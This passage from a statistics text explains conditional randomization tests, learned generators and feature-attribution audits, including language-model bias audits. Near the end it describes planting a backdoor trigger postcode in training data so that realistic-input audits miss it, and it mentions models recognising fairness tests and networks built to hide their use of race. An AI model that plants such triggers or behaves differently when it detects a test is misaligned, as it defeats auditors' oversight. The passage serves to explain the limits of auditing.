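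This is a conditional randomization test (CRT) with exact twins, because the auditor created the conditional distribution of the names and therefore knows it. Unlike an unpaired comparison of a network's outputs on real inputs and twins, this test can detect an effect, because the recorded scores are responses to the names actually assigned.

If the network is deterministic and the auditor can query it without limit, running every application under both names is simpler and more informative. The randomised version is useful when the output is partly random, when the auditor can submit each application only once, or when something unseen may change between queries. The p-value remains exact in all these cases, provided the submissions don't affect one another.

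The redraws must follow the same random procedure as the experiment. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether two OpenAI models would write more similar programs from a theory if it came as labelled instructions instead of prose. Each of 16 random decisions, taken from a public source of random numbers, set the format of 20 of the 320 requests. The test therefore compared the actual assignment with all 65,536 possible outcomes of 16 coin tosses. Redrawing the format of each request separately would have produced assignments that the experiment could not have produced. The results did not meet the criteria Panossian had set in advance for supporting the hypothesis.

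### Conjoint experiments

Social scientists and market researchers often randomise many features at once. In a conjoint experiment, as *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* explains, people judge alternatives whose attributes vary at random. For example, they might choose between two imaginary job candidates with different ages, qualifications and experience.

Ham, Imai and Janson (2022) applied the CRT to conjoint experiments in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*. They proved that when the researcher has randomised the attributes, X ⊥ Y | Z is equivalent to the causal statement that changing X while keeping Z fixed never changes the distribution of the responses. This statement covers only combinations of attributes that the experiment can produce.

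In one of the reanalysed experiments, 1,396 Americans each saw five pairs of imaginary immigrants and chose whom to admit. The designers had excluded some implausible combinations. For example, an immigrant fleeing persecution could come only from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia, and a doctor needed at least two years of college. Anyone who redraws the country of origin must follow these rules, which is easy because the designers wrote them down.

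The usual analysis of such data estimates an attribute's average effect over all the other attributes and all respondents, so opposite effects can cancel out. If some people favour immigrants from Mexico and others favour Europeans, the average may be near zero even though the country matters to almost everyone. Ham and colleagues used a statistic that also looks for combinations of attributes that matter together. Their p-value for Mexico versus Europe was 0.042, compared with 0.27 for the test of the average effect. In a second experiment, on whether the sex of congressional candidates matters to voters, their p-value was just under 0.03, compared with 0.40 for a similar test based on averages.

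A p-value of 0.042 is not strong evidence by itself. The p-value fell to 0.019 when Ham and colleagues added a measure of respondents' ethnocentrism, despite a smaller sample, but earlier analyses of the same data had already found that ethnocentrism mattered. Their simulations are clearer evidence for the method. The CRT had about 20 percentage points more power than the test of averages when combinations of attributes accounted for about 30% of the variation, and about 3 points less when combinations did not matter.

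### Audits of language models

The same design works when a language model replaces the respondents. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked 12 models to choose among five imaginary hotels with randomly assigned attributes. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. Being listed first helped a hotel about as much as a price cut of $12 a night. Management replies to reviews had an average effect of only 0.1 points.

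These are average effects, so the models may still respond to management replies in some cases, despite the last result. For example, belonging to a hotel chain counted against a hotel when the model was advising an environmentally conscious couple, but not when it was advising a business traveller. A CRT with a statistic like Ham and colleagues' could test for similar differences in the effect of management replies.

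Many audits of hiring decisions vary only the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, which they drew at random from lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave different answers to the two applications in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, a net advantage for White names of 2.1% of all pairs. If names made no difference, each of these 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to favour either name, and so uneven a split would almost never occur. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.0 percentage points in favour of Black names.

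A model with no overall gap may still respond to names. Each of the later models, including those whose gaps were indistinguishable from zero, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. The names may have helped some Black applicants and harmed others, or the models' answers may have varied even without a change of name. Gao and colleagues used a setting meant to make the answers deterministic, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that this setting does not remove all randomness. Submitting the same application twice under the same name would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

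Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups of names was significant after correction for multiple testing. To see how small an effect they could have detected, they added artificial disadvantages to the triage rankings. They estimated a disadvantage of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 places from zero. Moving a candidate to the top of the list mattered about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

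In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's additional checks, rewording the instructions seemed at first to put Black applicants at a disadvantage of 0.32 points. But in that subset of the data, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. Comparing names on the same applications shrank the difference to 0.01. Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so a small subset can be badly unbalanced.

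### The result applies to the inputs in the experiment

In a trio study, the children are real and inheritance randomises their genotypes. When an auditor writes the inputs instead, the test gives an exact p-value for those inputs, but the network may behave differently on the ones it receives in use. The on-support null then refers to the support of the experiment rather than that of real applications.

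Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little racial or gender bias when they gave models simple hiring prompts with an instruction to avoid discrimination. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the same models favoured Black over White and female over male candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. An audit that used only the simple prompts could have reported a null result that was correct for those prompts but did not hold in realistic conditions.

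Earlier audits also produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which models gave the least favourable advice to people with names associated with Black women, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names. The models, prompts and tasks differed, so each result could be correct for its own inputs.

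A model may also recognise an artificial input as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates who differed only in name, the models always declared a tie. When the models were later asked what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties make the comparison uninformative, but they don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference, because the models declared ties just as consistently when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the candidates also differed in quality, the models never declared a tie and rarely described the request as a fairness test unless the question suggested that answer.

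An auditor can reduce the problem by taking a random sample of real applications and randomly assigning only the names. The distribution of names is still known exactly, and the rest of each application is real. The result then applies to real applications with randomly assigned names. However, a name may suggest social class as well as race.

This works less well for postcode. If the auditor assigns postcodes from all over the country, many will contradict the applicant's town. Choosing at random among the postcodes in that town keeps the distribution known and avoids the contradiction, but may still put a low-income applicant on a street where nobody with that income lives. To avoid that as well, the auditor has to learn from data which postcodes occur with which incomes.

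## Twins drawn from a learned generator

A conditional distribution learned from past applications will be slightly wrong, so neither the twins nor the p-value will be exact. Berrett and colleagues proved a limit on how much this error can affect the p-value's validity.

They measure the generator's error by total variation distance. Take any event that a column of n postcodes could satisfy, such as "more than half are above average", and compare its probability under the true conditional distribution with its probability under the learned one. The total variation distance is the largest gap over all possible events:

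d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A,

where P is the true distribution of the whole column given the other features and Q is the learned one. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no column could come from both.

The theorem says that if the label null is true, the CRT's false positive rate at level α is at most α + d(P, Q). The auditor must have chosen the generator and the statistic without using the postcodes or repayment records in the test. The proof is short:

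1. Imagine replacing the real column with one more column from the generator. All K + 1 columns then come from Q, so they are exchangeable, and the test rejects with probability at most α.
2. Now put the real column back. Under the label null it comes from P, so the probability of any event, including a rejection, changes by at most d(P, Q).

Berrett and colleagues also showed that, with many sets of twins, there is a statistic and a level α for which the CRT's false positive rate exceeds α by almost d(P, Q).

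### A larger test needs a better generator

The distance is between whole columns, so it grows with the number of inputs. Suppose the generator has the right shape and spread, but its mean is off by 0.05 standard deviations for every applicant. The average deviation of n postcodes from their expected values has a standard deviation 1/√n times that of a single postcode, so the error is 0.05√n standard deviations of that average. Two normal distributions whose means are s standard deviations apart have a total variation distance of 2Φ(s/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. With s = 0.05√n, the distance is 2Φ(0.025√n) − 1.

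| Inputs in the test | Total variation distance | Highest possible false positive rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 47% |

The last column is lower than 5% plus the distance because the rejection rate exceeds the test's level by the most at a level other than 5%. With 1,000 inputs, this happens at the 21% level, where the test rejects 79% of the time.

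An error too small to matter with 10 applicants can invalidate a test with 1,000. To keep the distance at 0.20 with 1,000 applicants, the auditor would have to reduce the error from 0.05 to about 0.016 standard deviations.

The worst statistic in this example adds up how far each postcode lies from the generator's prediction, but nobody would choose it because it ignores repayment. An error that shifts every postcode by the same amount doesn't change the correlation between postcode and repayment. Errors that vary with income can change it, so they are more dangerous. If high earners repay more often, and the generator puts their postcodes slightly too low and low earners' slightly too high, the real postcodes will be more strongly correlated with repayment than the redrawn ones, even under the label null.

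Berrett and colleagues give a rule for generators with a fixed number of parameters, k. The number of unlabelled training records, N, should be much larger than n · k, because the distance is roughly proportional to √(nk / N). For n = 1,000 applicants and a linear generator with k = 20 parameters, n · k is 20,000. If the errors are normal, their argument implies that the distance is at most about half of √(nk / N), which is 0.16 with 200,000 training records and 0.05 with two million. Generators that assume no particular form usually need even more data.

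This rule is conservative for ordinary test statistics. Berrett and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 test records and 20 other features, using the correlation between the tested feature and the outcome as the test statistic. The false positive rate was very close to 5% once the generator was fitted to more than 50 unlabelled records, although n · k was about 1,000.

Yang and colleagues use a cruder version of the bound, which multiplies the average distance for a single input by n. With the distance of 0.02 per input in the example above, this version gives 0.2 for 10 inputs and is uninformative beyond 50 inputs. They point out that an estimator's error typically shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so training on as many records as the test uses is not enough to bring this bound to zero. They also note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

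### Shuffling instead of redrawing

The conditional permutation test, which shuffles the real postcodes instead of redrawing them, can avoid some of these errors. Trying every arrangement is impossible, so Berrett and colleagues shuffle in rounds:

1. Divide the applicants into random pairs.
2. For each pair, decide at random whether to exchange their postcodes. The odds in favour are the likelihood of the two postcodes after the exchange divided by their likelihood before it.
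3. Form new pairs and repeat, for 50 rounds in their experiments.

In the example with two features, if one applicant's income and postcode are both one standard deviation above average and another's are both one below, the probability of an exchange is about 1 in 7,000. If their incomes differ by only 0.5 standard deviations and their postcodes by 0.4, with the same applicant higher on both, the probability is 39%.

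The shuffled copies must be exchangeable with the real column, so the auditor first shuffles the real column for 50 rounds to get a common starting point. The auditor then makes each copy by shuffling that starting point for another 50 rounds. The real column and every copy are therefore 50 rounds from the starting point.

Every copy contains exactly the real postcodes, so their overall distribution is always correct. The generator only has to model how postcodes relate to the other features. More precisely, multiplying the learned density q(x | z) by any function of x alone, or of z alone, doesn't change the test, because those factors are the same for every arrangement of the postcodes.

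If a normal distribution's mean is off by the same amount for everyone, it differs from the true distribution only by such factors. In the worked example, the conditional permutation test would therefore keep its false positive rate at or below 5% for any number of applicants.

The permutation test has no such protection against errors that vary with income, though the general bound still applies. Berrett and colleagues simulated a generator that assumed a linear relationship when the true one was curved. Both the permutation test and the CRT rejected too often, but in many cases the permutation test's excess was much smaller. When the generator was correct, the permutation test had slightly less power than the CRT.

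### Which null hypotheses a bad generator can falsely reject

The theorem limits false rejections of the label null. A paired comparison needs no such limit for the function null, because if a network never responds to postcode, changing only the postcode leaves its output the same, however poor the generator is. This reasoning does not apply to a language model that rewrites a whole sentence to change one concept, because it changes more than that concept.

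The on-support null is more vulnerable. In the population where postcode and income never differ by more than 3, network C satisfies this null. But suppose 1% of the generator's twins have a larger mismatch, and network C gives those twins its bonus. With 1,000 applicants, the chance that a set of twins contains no such case is about 1 in 23,000, so the p-value will almost always be the smallest possible, and the auditor will reject a true null hypothesis.

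In a test of the label null, the effect of an inaccurate generator depends on the network. Suppose repayment depends only on income and noise, and the generator's postcodes are too high by 0.3. In the holdout randomisation test, network B's mean squared error rises by 0.09 on the twins, so with enough borrowers the test will falsely reject the null. Network A's error doesn't change, and the error of a network that outputs income plus 0.1 times postcode rises by only 0.0009.

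Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) proved in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that the measured importance of a feature that satisfies the label null tends to zero if either the generator becomes accurate or the model stops responding to the feature. They call this double robustness. In linear models, the bias in this importance score shrinks with the square of the estimation errors, while the bias from removing the feature and retraining shrinks only in proportion to them. But a small importance score does not guarantee a valid p-value, because the network with a weight of 0.1 would still produce a false rejection in a large enough sample.

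Generator errors affect measurements less than they affect tests. Suppose the auditor reports the share of twins whose output differs from the original's by more than δ. A faulty generator can bias that share by at most the average total variation distance for a single input, however large the sample. If the generator's mean is off by 0.05 standard deviations, the bias is at most two percentage points. With network C and the 1% of impossible twins, the auditor would report that about 1% of scores change, when the correct share is zero. This error is small, whereas the p-value was strong evidence for the wrong conclusion.

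### Generators in recent use

*Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* (2026) describes tests whose generators are adversarial networks, diffusion models or flow models. Other researchers have used models designed for tabular data.

TabPFN is a network trained in advance on a huge number of synthetic tables. Given a new table, it predicts a distribution for a missing value without further training. Mohamed Salem, in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, used TabPFN both to redraw the tested feature and to predict the outcome. The test statistic was the average log-likelihood of the outcomes in a held-out 20% of the records, and each test used 1,000 redraws.

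Salem tried this on 11 synthetic datasets, five times each. At a nominal 5% level, the false positive rate was between 0 and 0.04 on nine datasets, 0.07 on one, and 0.10 on one with two strongly correlated features. The 0.10 is only two rejections in 20 tests, and a test with a true false positive rate of 5% would produce at least two about a quarter of the time. Across all the datasets, the figures imply about eight false positives in 280 tests, or 3%. The experiment therefore shows no general excess of false positives, but it is too small to rule one out for correlated features, which are the hard case.

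Power was 1.00 on eight datasets, 0.60 and 0.40 on two others, and 0 on the last, where the relevant feature was almost a copy of another one, so even exact twins would have been very close to the real inputs.

The theorem gives this method no guarantee. Salem draws each new value of a continuous feature from a grid of 200 predicted quantiles. A continuous distribution almost never produces a value on the grid, so the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions is 1. A statistic that checked for grid values would always tell the real column from the redrawn ones. The log-likelihood doesn't detect grid values, which is presumably why the false positive rates were still reasonable.

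Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, use decision trees instead of a neural network:

1. Shuffle every column separately to make crude synthetic records.
2. Train a random forest to tell real records from synthetic ones. Each tree sorts similar records into small groups called leaves.
3. Make better synthetic records by choosing a leaf and drawing each feature separately from the real values in it.
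4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the forest's accuracy falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

To redraw a postcode, the generator favours leaves that match the applicant's other features, then draws from the postcodes in the chosen leaf.

Their main simulation used 10,000 datasets of 1,000 records, with ten normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features. They compared prediction errors on real and redrawn records with a paired t-test instead of the CRT's ranking. With at least 20 records per leaf, the test wrongly detected an effect about 5% of the time for a feature that had none. For strong effects, power reached 100% with every prediction model except a linear one on nonlinear data.

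The result depended on leaf size. Very small leaves left little variety in the redrawn values, so the false positive rate fell below 5% and power fell too. Large leaves grouped dissimilar records together, which made redrawing more like plain shuffling and pushed the false positive rate slightly above 5%. An auditor with real data can't see which leaf size gives 5%, the way a researcher can in a simulation.

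Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data, and they redraw a feature by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by the values of the other features. Results conflict. *Conditional Diffusion Models Based Conditional Independence Testing* (2024) trained one on 500 records, tested on another 500, and reported good control of false positives and high power. *Score-based Generative Modeling for Conditional Independence Testing* (2025), which proposes a rival method, ran the same test with the test's default settings and found consistently low power, even when the dependence was strong.

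Yang and colleagues make up for scarce training data by adding records from related populations, giving more weight to populations that resemble the one being tested. A lender, for example, could add applications from other regions. In simulations with 500 records from each of 11 populations and between 5 and 100 other features, the false positive rate generally stayed close to 5%. It was never higher than the earlier diffusion test's rate, and the two tests had comparable power. But each setting was run only 100 times, which is usually too few to distinguish a true rate of 8% from 5%.

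They also used measurements of proteins in human immune cells under 14 experimental conditions. A reference graph of how the proteins affect each other supplied 50 cases of conditional independence and 40 of dependence. Their reported scores imply that the new test wrongly rejected 2 of the 50 and detected 23 of the 40, while the earlier diffusion test wrongly rejected 1 and detected 16. When they merged all 14 conditions before running the earlier test, it wrongly rejected 23 of the 50, so more data helps only if it comes from a similar enough population.

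### Can a classifier tell twins from real inputs?

An auditor can check a generator by training a classifier to distinguish real applications from twins, then measuring its accuracy on applicants that neither the generator nor the classifier has seen. Accuracy clearly above 50% means the generator is wrong, and the features the classifier relies on may show where the error is.

Accuracy near 50% is much weaker evidence. With equal numbers of real inputs and twins, the best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the total variation distance for a single input. That is 51% in the example where the mean is off by 0.05 standard deviations. The auditor would need about 15,000 held-out cases to distinguish 51% from 50% reliably, but the same error can give a CRT with only 1,000 applicants a false positive rate of 47%. Comparing the average real postcode with the generator's predictions would need only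 about 2,500 cases, but the auditor would have to know to look for that error.

A classifier can also miss a fault because it is too simple or has too little training data. It cannot detect a generator that copies the real postcode, because the twins would be perfectly realistic. The test would then have no power.

### Planting features with known effects

To check for false positives, an auditor can keep the real applications and simulate the repayment records. If the simulated records depend on income and chance but not on postcode, the label null is true, and the complete test should reject it at most 5% of the time. With 400 simulated sets of records, the auditor can estimate the false positive rate to within about two percentage points.

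The check covers only the kinds of outcome the auditor invents. Suppose postcode rises with income along a curve, but the generator fits a straight line. If the invented repayments also follow a straight line, the generator's errors may be uncorrelated with them, and the test will appear to work. The test could still give false positives on real repayments that follow the curve.

*Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (Pan, de Mathelin and Tansey, 2026) therefore uses an optimiser to search for the worst case. The optimiser chooses which real features affect an invented outcome, and how, to make the test's errors as frequent as possible. The test is then made stricter to compensate. If a nominal level of 1% gives 5% false positives in the worst case, an auditor who wants a 5% rate would test at 1%. On gene activity data from cancer cell lines, with invented outcomes, this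 correction brought the false discovery rate back to its target.

The guarantee holds only if the real outcome depends on the features in one of the ways the optimiser can search. Pan and colleagues warn that too narrow a search corrects too little and too broad a search reduces the test's power. Yang and colleagues tried one of the corrected tests in simulations, and it still produced far too many false positives.

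When the question is about the network, the auditor can check the generator by planting a network with known behaviour instead of an outcome. A network that ignores postcode will pass with any generator that changes only the postcode, so it checks only that nothing else changes. It is more useful to plant a program that outputs 1 if the postcode lies outside the applicant's town and 0 otherwise. Any change in its output means that the generator has produced an impossible combination of town and postcode. But the auditor can write such programs only for impossible combinations they have thought of.

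The auditor can check the test's power by planting a feature that is known to matter. They could invent repayments that depend on postcode, or plant a network that outputs the postcode, like network B, and measure how much its output changes. This would detect the generator that copies real postcodes, because the output would never change. It would also detect a forest whose leaves are too small.

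An inaccurate generator can pass this check. Plain shuffling would pass easily, because it changes network B's output by 1.13 on average, compared with 0.68 for exact twins. A test that detects a planted straight-line effect may still miss an effect that appears only in combination with another feature.

### Trying a second generator

If the results from two generators differ by more than chance can explain, at least one of them is wrong. In a simulation by Blesch and colleagues, the random forest generator produced importance scores close to the correct ones, while a method based on knockoffs assigned zero importance to a feature that directly affected the outcome. They knew which was right because they had written the formula for the data. An auditor wouldn't have that formula, so couldn't tell from the disagreement alone which generator was wrong.

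Agreement between results from different generators is reassuring only to the extent that the generators would make different mistakes. Berrett and colleagues ran the CRT and the conditional permutation test on 7,346 bicycle hires in Washington, D.C., to test whether ride length was related to customer type, date or day of the week, given the route and time of day. Both tests gave a p-value of 0.001 for customer type. The two p-values were 0.13 and 0.11 for date, and 0.21 and 0.20 for day of the week.

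An error that adds the same amount to every ride does not affect the permutation test, so the close match suggests that no such error was distorting the CRT. But both tests used the same normal distributions, fitted to 149,912 rides from the months before and after. If those distributions misrepresented how the length of a ride depends on the route, both p-values could be wrong in the same way.

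## Inputs the network was never trained on

A learned generator can produce a twin outside the support by mistake. Many popular attribution methods, which score each feature by its contribution to the output, routinely create inputs outside the support because they don't use a generator. They may black out part of an image, delete a word or shuffle a column, and then run the network on the result.

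Network C scores applicants by income but adds a bonus of 5 when postcode and income differ by more than 3. Among real applicants, the difference between the two features has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a difference of 3 is 4.7 standard deviations, and only about two applicants in a million exceed it. Shuffling the postcodes removes the correlation and raises the variance to 2. A difference of 3 is then only 2.1 standard deviations, and about 3.4% of the shuffled applicants get the bonus. If the auditor instead tries to delete postcode by giving everyone the average one, the bonus goes to anyone whose income is more than 3 from the average, which is 0.27% of applicants.

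| How the auditor changes the postcode | Changed applications with the bonus | Average absolute change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 0.0002% | 0.00002 |
| Average postcode for everyone | 0.27% | 0.014 |
| Shuffling | 3.4% | 0.17 |

Shuffled postcodes trigger the bonus about 16,000 times as often as real applications do. Computing the total Sobol' index from them would give 0.42 for network C, which is higher than the 0.36 that exact twins gave for network B, even though network B uses only postcode.

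As evidence against the function null, the shuffled result is perfectly sound. It is a very poor guide to how the lender scores people.

### Far from the data, outputs depend on accidents of training

Nobody designed the formulas inside a trained network, so its behaviour on inputs unlike its training data is usually less orderly than network C's. Hooker and Mentch show this with a simulation in which the outcome is x1 plus a little noise, and x2 has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained 100 random forests on samples of 200 records. Where there was training data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1. In the corners without data, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions also depended on x2.

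The reason is that a tree divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each one. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some records. For the corner with high x1 and low x2, these may be records where both features are high or records where both are low, and the forest averages over trees of both kinds.

Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks on the same kind of data, and the networks disagreed with each other much more on inputs away from the data than on inputs among it. More training data only partly fixes this. In a variant of their ten-feature simulation, when two features were weakly correlated, their inflated importance disappeared as the sample grew, but when the correlation was strong, some of the inflation remained at 5,000 records.

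Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to such inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, but outputs on unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on the random starting weights and on technical settings. A more common objection is that a drop in accuracy might come from the strangeness of the input instead of the loss of the feature. They think this objection is too weak, because for a single trained network it is clear that replacing the feature caused the output to change.

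One example is a classifier trained on single words to tell positive from negative ones. To explain a prediction, an attribution method replaces the word with a special mask symbol and compares the two outputs. The mask symbol never appeared in training, so retraining the classifier from a different random initialization could change its output for that symbol, and therefore every explanation.

The effect can be easy to see in images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a then-common type of image classifier. Its predictions shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions were unrelated to the original subject. They also explained the classifier's decisions with LIME, a method that switches parts of an input off and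 on and fits a simple model to the results. They tried eight different colours for filling in the parts switched off, and the explanations for different colours agreed hardly more than random ones would.

Vision transformers, a newer design, process an image as a set of separate patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out entirely, which largely solved the problem. This doesn't help when the analyst blacks patches out instead, as many tools do. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly detects a brain tumour in a scan but answers "healthy" when other parts of the scan are blacked out and the tumour is left visible.

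### Repairing the network, or the shuffle

Hase and colleagues proposed training the network on altered inputs too. They added a copy of every training text with most of its words removed and the same correct answer. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and after this training the method of removing words made almost no difference.

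The remedy in that study produces a new network, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain the lender's existing one. Retraining without postcode has the same drawback. The study's models, BERT and RoBERTa, are now several generations old, but the drawback applies to a network of any age.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's outputs without changing the network. They run it on original and partly blacked-out inputs, then fit a linear formula that turns the outputs on the altered inputs into the answers on the originals. With two possible answers, the formula has only six numbers to fit. On medical images, text and tables, this correction often worked as well as retraining or better.

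It is less clear whether the explanation is faithful after the correction. The method counts any shift in the mix of answers as bias, but a shift towards "healthy" is reasonable when some of the black patches cover tumours. However, Sridhar and colleagues found the shift even when they avoided covering the areas most likely to contain a tumour. An explanation of the corrected outputs still describes the network and the correction formula together, while the hospital may be using only the network.

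An auditor can also shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a normal scale by rank, so that the median becomes 0 and a value higher than 97.7% of the others becomes 2. They predict the tested feature from the others on this scale, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions, and convert the results to the original scale. If the converted features are jointly normal, the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones.

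One test of restricted shuffling used Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature formula and 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 records. When the correlation between the first two features rises from 0 to 0.9, the correct importance of each, measured with exact twins, falls from 0.167 to 0.033. Restricted shuffling came close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks, but its results for random forests varied more.

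The largest effect was in a set of 506 records of Boston house prices from 1978. For one model, a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, shuffling the feature for land zoned for large plots raised the mean squared error by about 220, although guessing the average price every time would give an error of only 84. Restricted shuffling raised the error by 0.72, and another restricted version, based on knockoffs, raised it by 54. In theory the two restricted versions should agree, so the theory's assumptions probably don't hold for these data.

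Extrapolation mattered much less for the other two models. The random forest's scores barely changed, probably because a forest averages prices from its training data and so cannot predict a price outside their range. The neural network kept the same top features, but one of them looked about four times as important with free shuffling. Not all of that gap is error, since shuffling changes even network B's scores more than exact twins do.

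### A baseline value instead of a twin

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, avoid both shuffling and generators. Their significance test works with any trained model:

1. Choose a baseline value for the tested feature, such as its average in the training data.
2. For each held-out record, measure how well the model predicts the true outcome with the real value, and how well with the baseline value.
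3. Count the records on which the real value gives the better prediction.
4. Reject if the count is higher than fair coin tosses would plausibly produce. With 1,000 records and a 5% level, this means 527 or more.

The null hypothesis is that the median improvement is zero or less. The test needs no model of how the features are related, and its false positive rate is correct for any number of independent records.

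In a simulation with a neural network, 12 of 19 features affected the outcome. Over ten runs with 500,000 test records each, AICO found all 12 every time and never reported any of the other seven at the 5% level. The holdout randomisation test also found all 12, with four false positives in 70 tests, which is about what a 5% test should give. The conditional permutation test had 11 false positives. Both of these tests relied on learned generators, and small errors in a generator matter more with so many test records. AICO was more than 1,000 times faster than the next fastest test.

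The drawback is that the baseline applicants may not be realistic. For a yes-or-no feature, Giesecke and colleagues suggest the opposite of the real value as one possible baseline, which in a medical dataset would record every man as pregnant. They advise against baselines far from the data and suggest moving to a nearby real record, but the test does not enforce this. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on a choice of this kind, and that researchers should state which one they made.

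The null hypothesis is different too. Giesecke and colleagues proved that a feature satisfying the label null has no effect in their test if the model outputs exactly the average outcome for each combination of features. Real networks don't output exactly that average, and the gap can be large. Suppose the lender runs network B, and repayment is income plus noise with variance 1, so postcode adds nothing once income is known. The real postcode still gives a better prediction than the average postcode for 58% of applicants, because it acts as a proxy for income. With 1,000 applicants, AICO will almost always reject, while the holdout test with exact twins would reject at most 5% of the time.

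This matters for one application, which tested a model of credit card default on data from 30,000 card holders in Taiwan. Gender, marital status and age, which US lending law protects, were significant. The result is good evidence that the model responds to these features, but weaker evidence that they carry information about default that the other features lack.

Because the test uses a median, it also misses effects on a minority of inputs. If a network used postcode for only 40% of applicants, the real value could improve at most 40% of the predictions, and the test would almost never reject the null hypothesis. Conversely, a tiny effect can lead to rejection if it is common. In a second simulation, the test firmly rejected the null hypothesis for a feature whose median effect was about 10⁻¹⁷.

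### Generators leave traces

A twin can look realistic to a person and still be unlike any real input. People could see the badly filled patch of sky in the airship photograph, but they usually can't see the fault that Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*.

Many image generators that fill in a missing region first compress the whole picture and then reconstruct it, which slightly alters every part of the image, including the parts that were supposed to stay the same. Nebioglu and colleagues tested how this affects a network that detects AI-generated images. The network flagged 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% of photographs that had only been compressed and reconstructed, with nothing filled in. It flagged 89% of pictures with a filled region, but only 11% when the researchers copied the original pixels back everywhere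 outside that region.

Redrawing one patch this way therefore changes the entire image. A change in the network's output might come from changes outside the patch, so it would not even disprove the function null. Copying the original pixels back outside the patch fixes this, but the patch still comes from a generator. When Nebioglu and colleagues showed the same detector only the filled region, its accuracy was about 75%.

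Detectors are an extreme case because they are built to respond to such traces, but other networks can also respond to a generator's style. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested networks that search for passages relevant to a question. Each passage had a human-written version and a version that the language model Llama 2 had rewritten with the same meaning. On one dataset, a network called Contriever ranked the right human version first for 23.5% of questions and the right rewritten version first for 19.6%. After further training on a standard collection of search queries, the preference reversed, with 25.9% for the human version and 32.5% for the rewritten one.

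The rewritten passages were also shorter on average, so the preference may be partly about length or wording. Either way, an auditor cannot measure the effect of a generator's style on one network and subtract it from another network's results.

A better control is to compare two twins of the same input. Both have been through the generator, so a trace they share cannot explain a difference between the network's outputs. If the twins are exact, this comparison measures how much the output varies just as well as comparing the real input with a twin. The auditor can then compare the real input with both twins. If these gaps are consistently larger than the gap between the twins, that suggests the network is reacting to the generator.

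### A trigger that natural data never contains

The discussion so far has favoured keeping inputs within the support of the data distribution. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) defines attribution so that a score is valid only if the data distribution supports it, and treats the model's behaviour elsewhere as irrelevant.

Using only realistic inputs seems right for explaining ordinary predictions. An applicant who wants to know why she got a low score has no interest in what the network does with impossible applications. It also makes cheating harder. Sridhar and colleagues warn that someone could exploit how unusual altered inputs look to hide a model's use of race or gender. A lender's network could, for instance, use postcode on realistic applications and ignore it on unrealistic ones. Shuffling would understate the network's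 use of postcode, but exact twins would reveal it.

Suppose someone with access to the training data adds 500 invented borrowers with the postcode 00007, which no German address has, and records all of them as having repaid. The network learns to give borrowers with that postcode the highest score and to score everyone else by income. Security researchers call such a hidden rule a backdoor and the input that activates it a trigger.

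The function null is false for this network, but the on-support null is true on natural applications, so exact twins will never change a score, however many the auditor generates. Making the generator more accurate doesn't help, because an accurate generator never produces the trigger postcode, 00007. Shuffling postcodes also fails, because it only reuses real ones. Setting the postcode to zero misses this trigger too, though it would have found a trigger of 00000.

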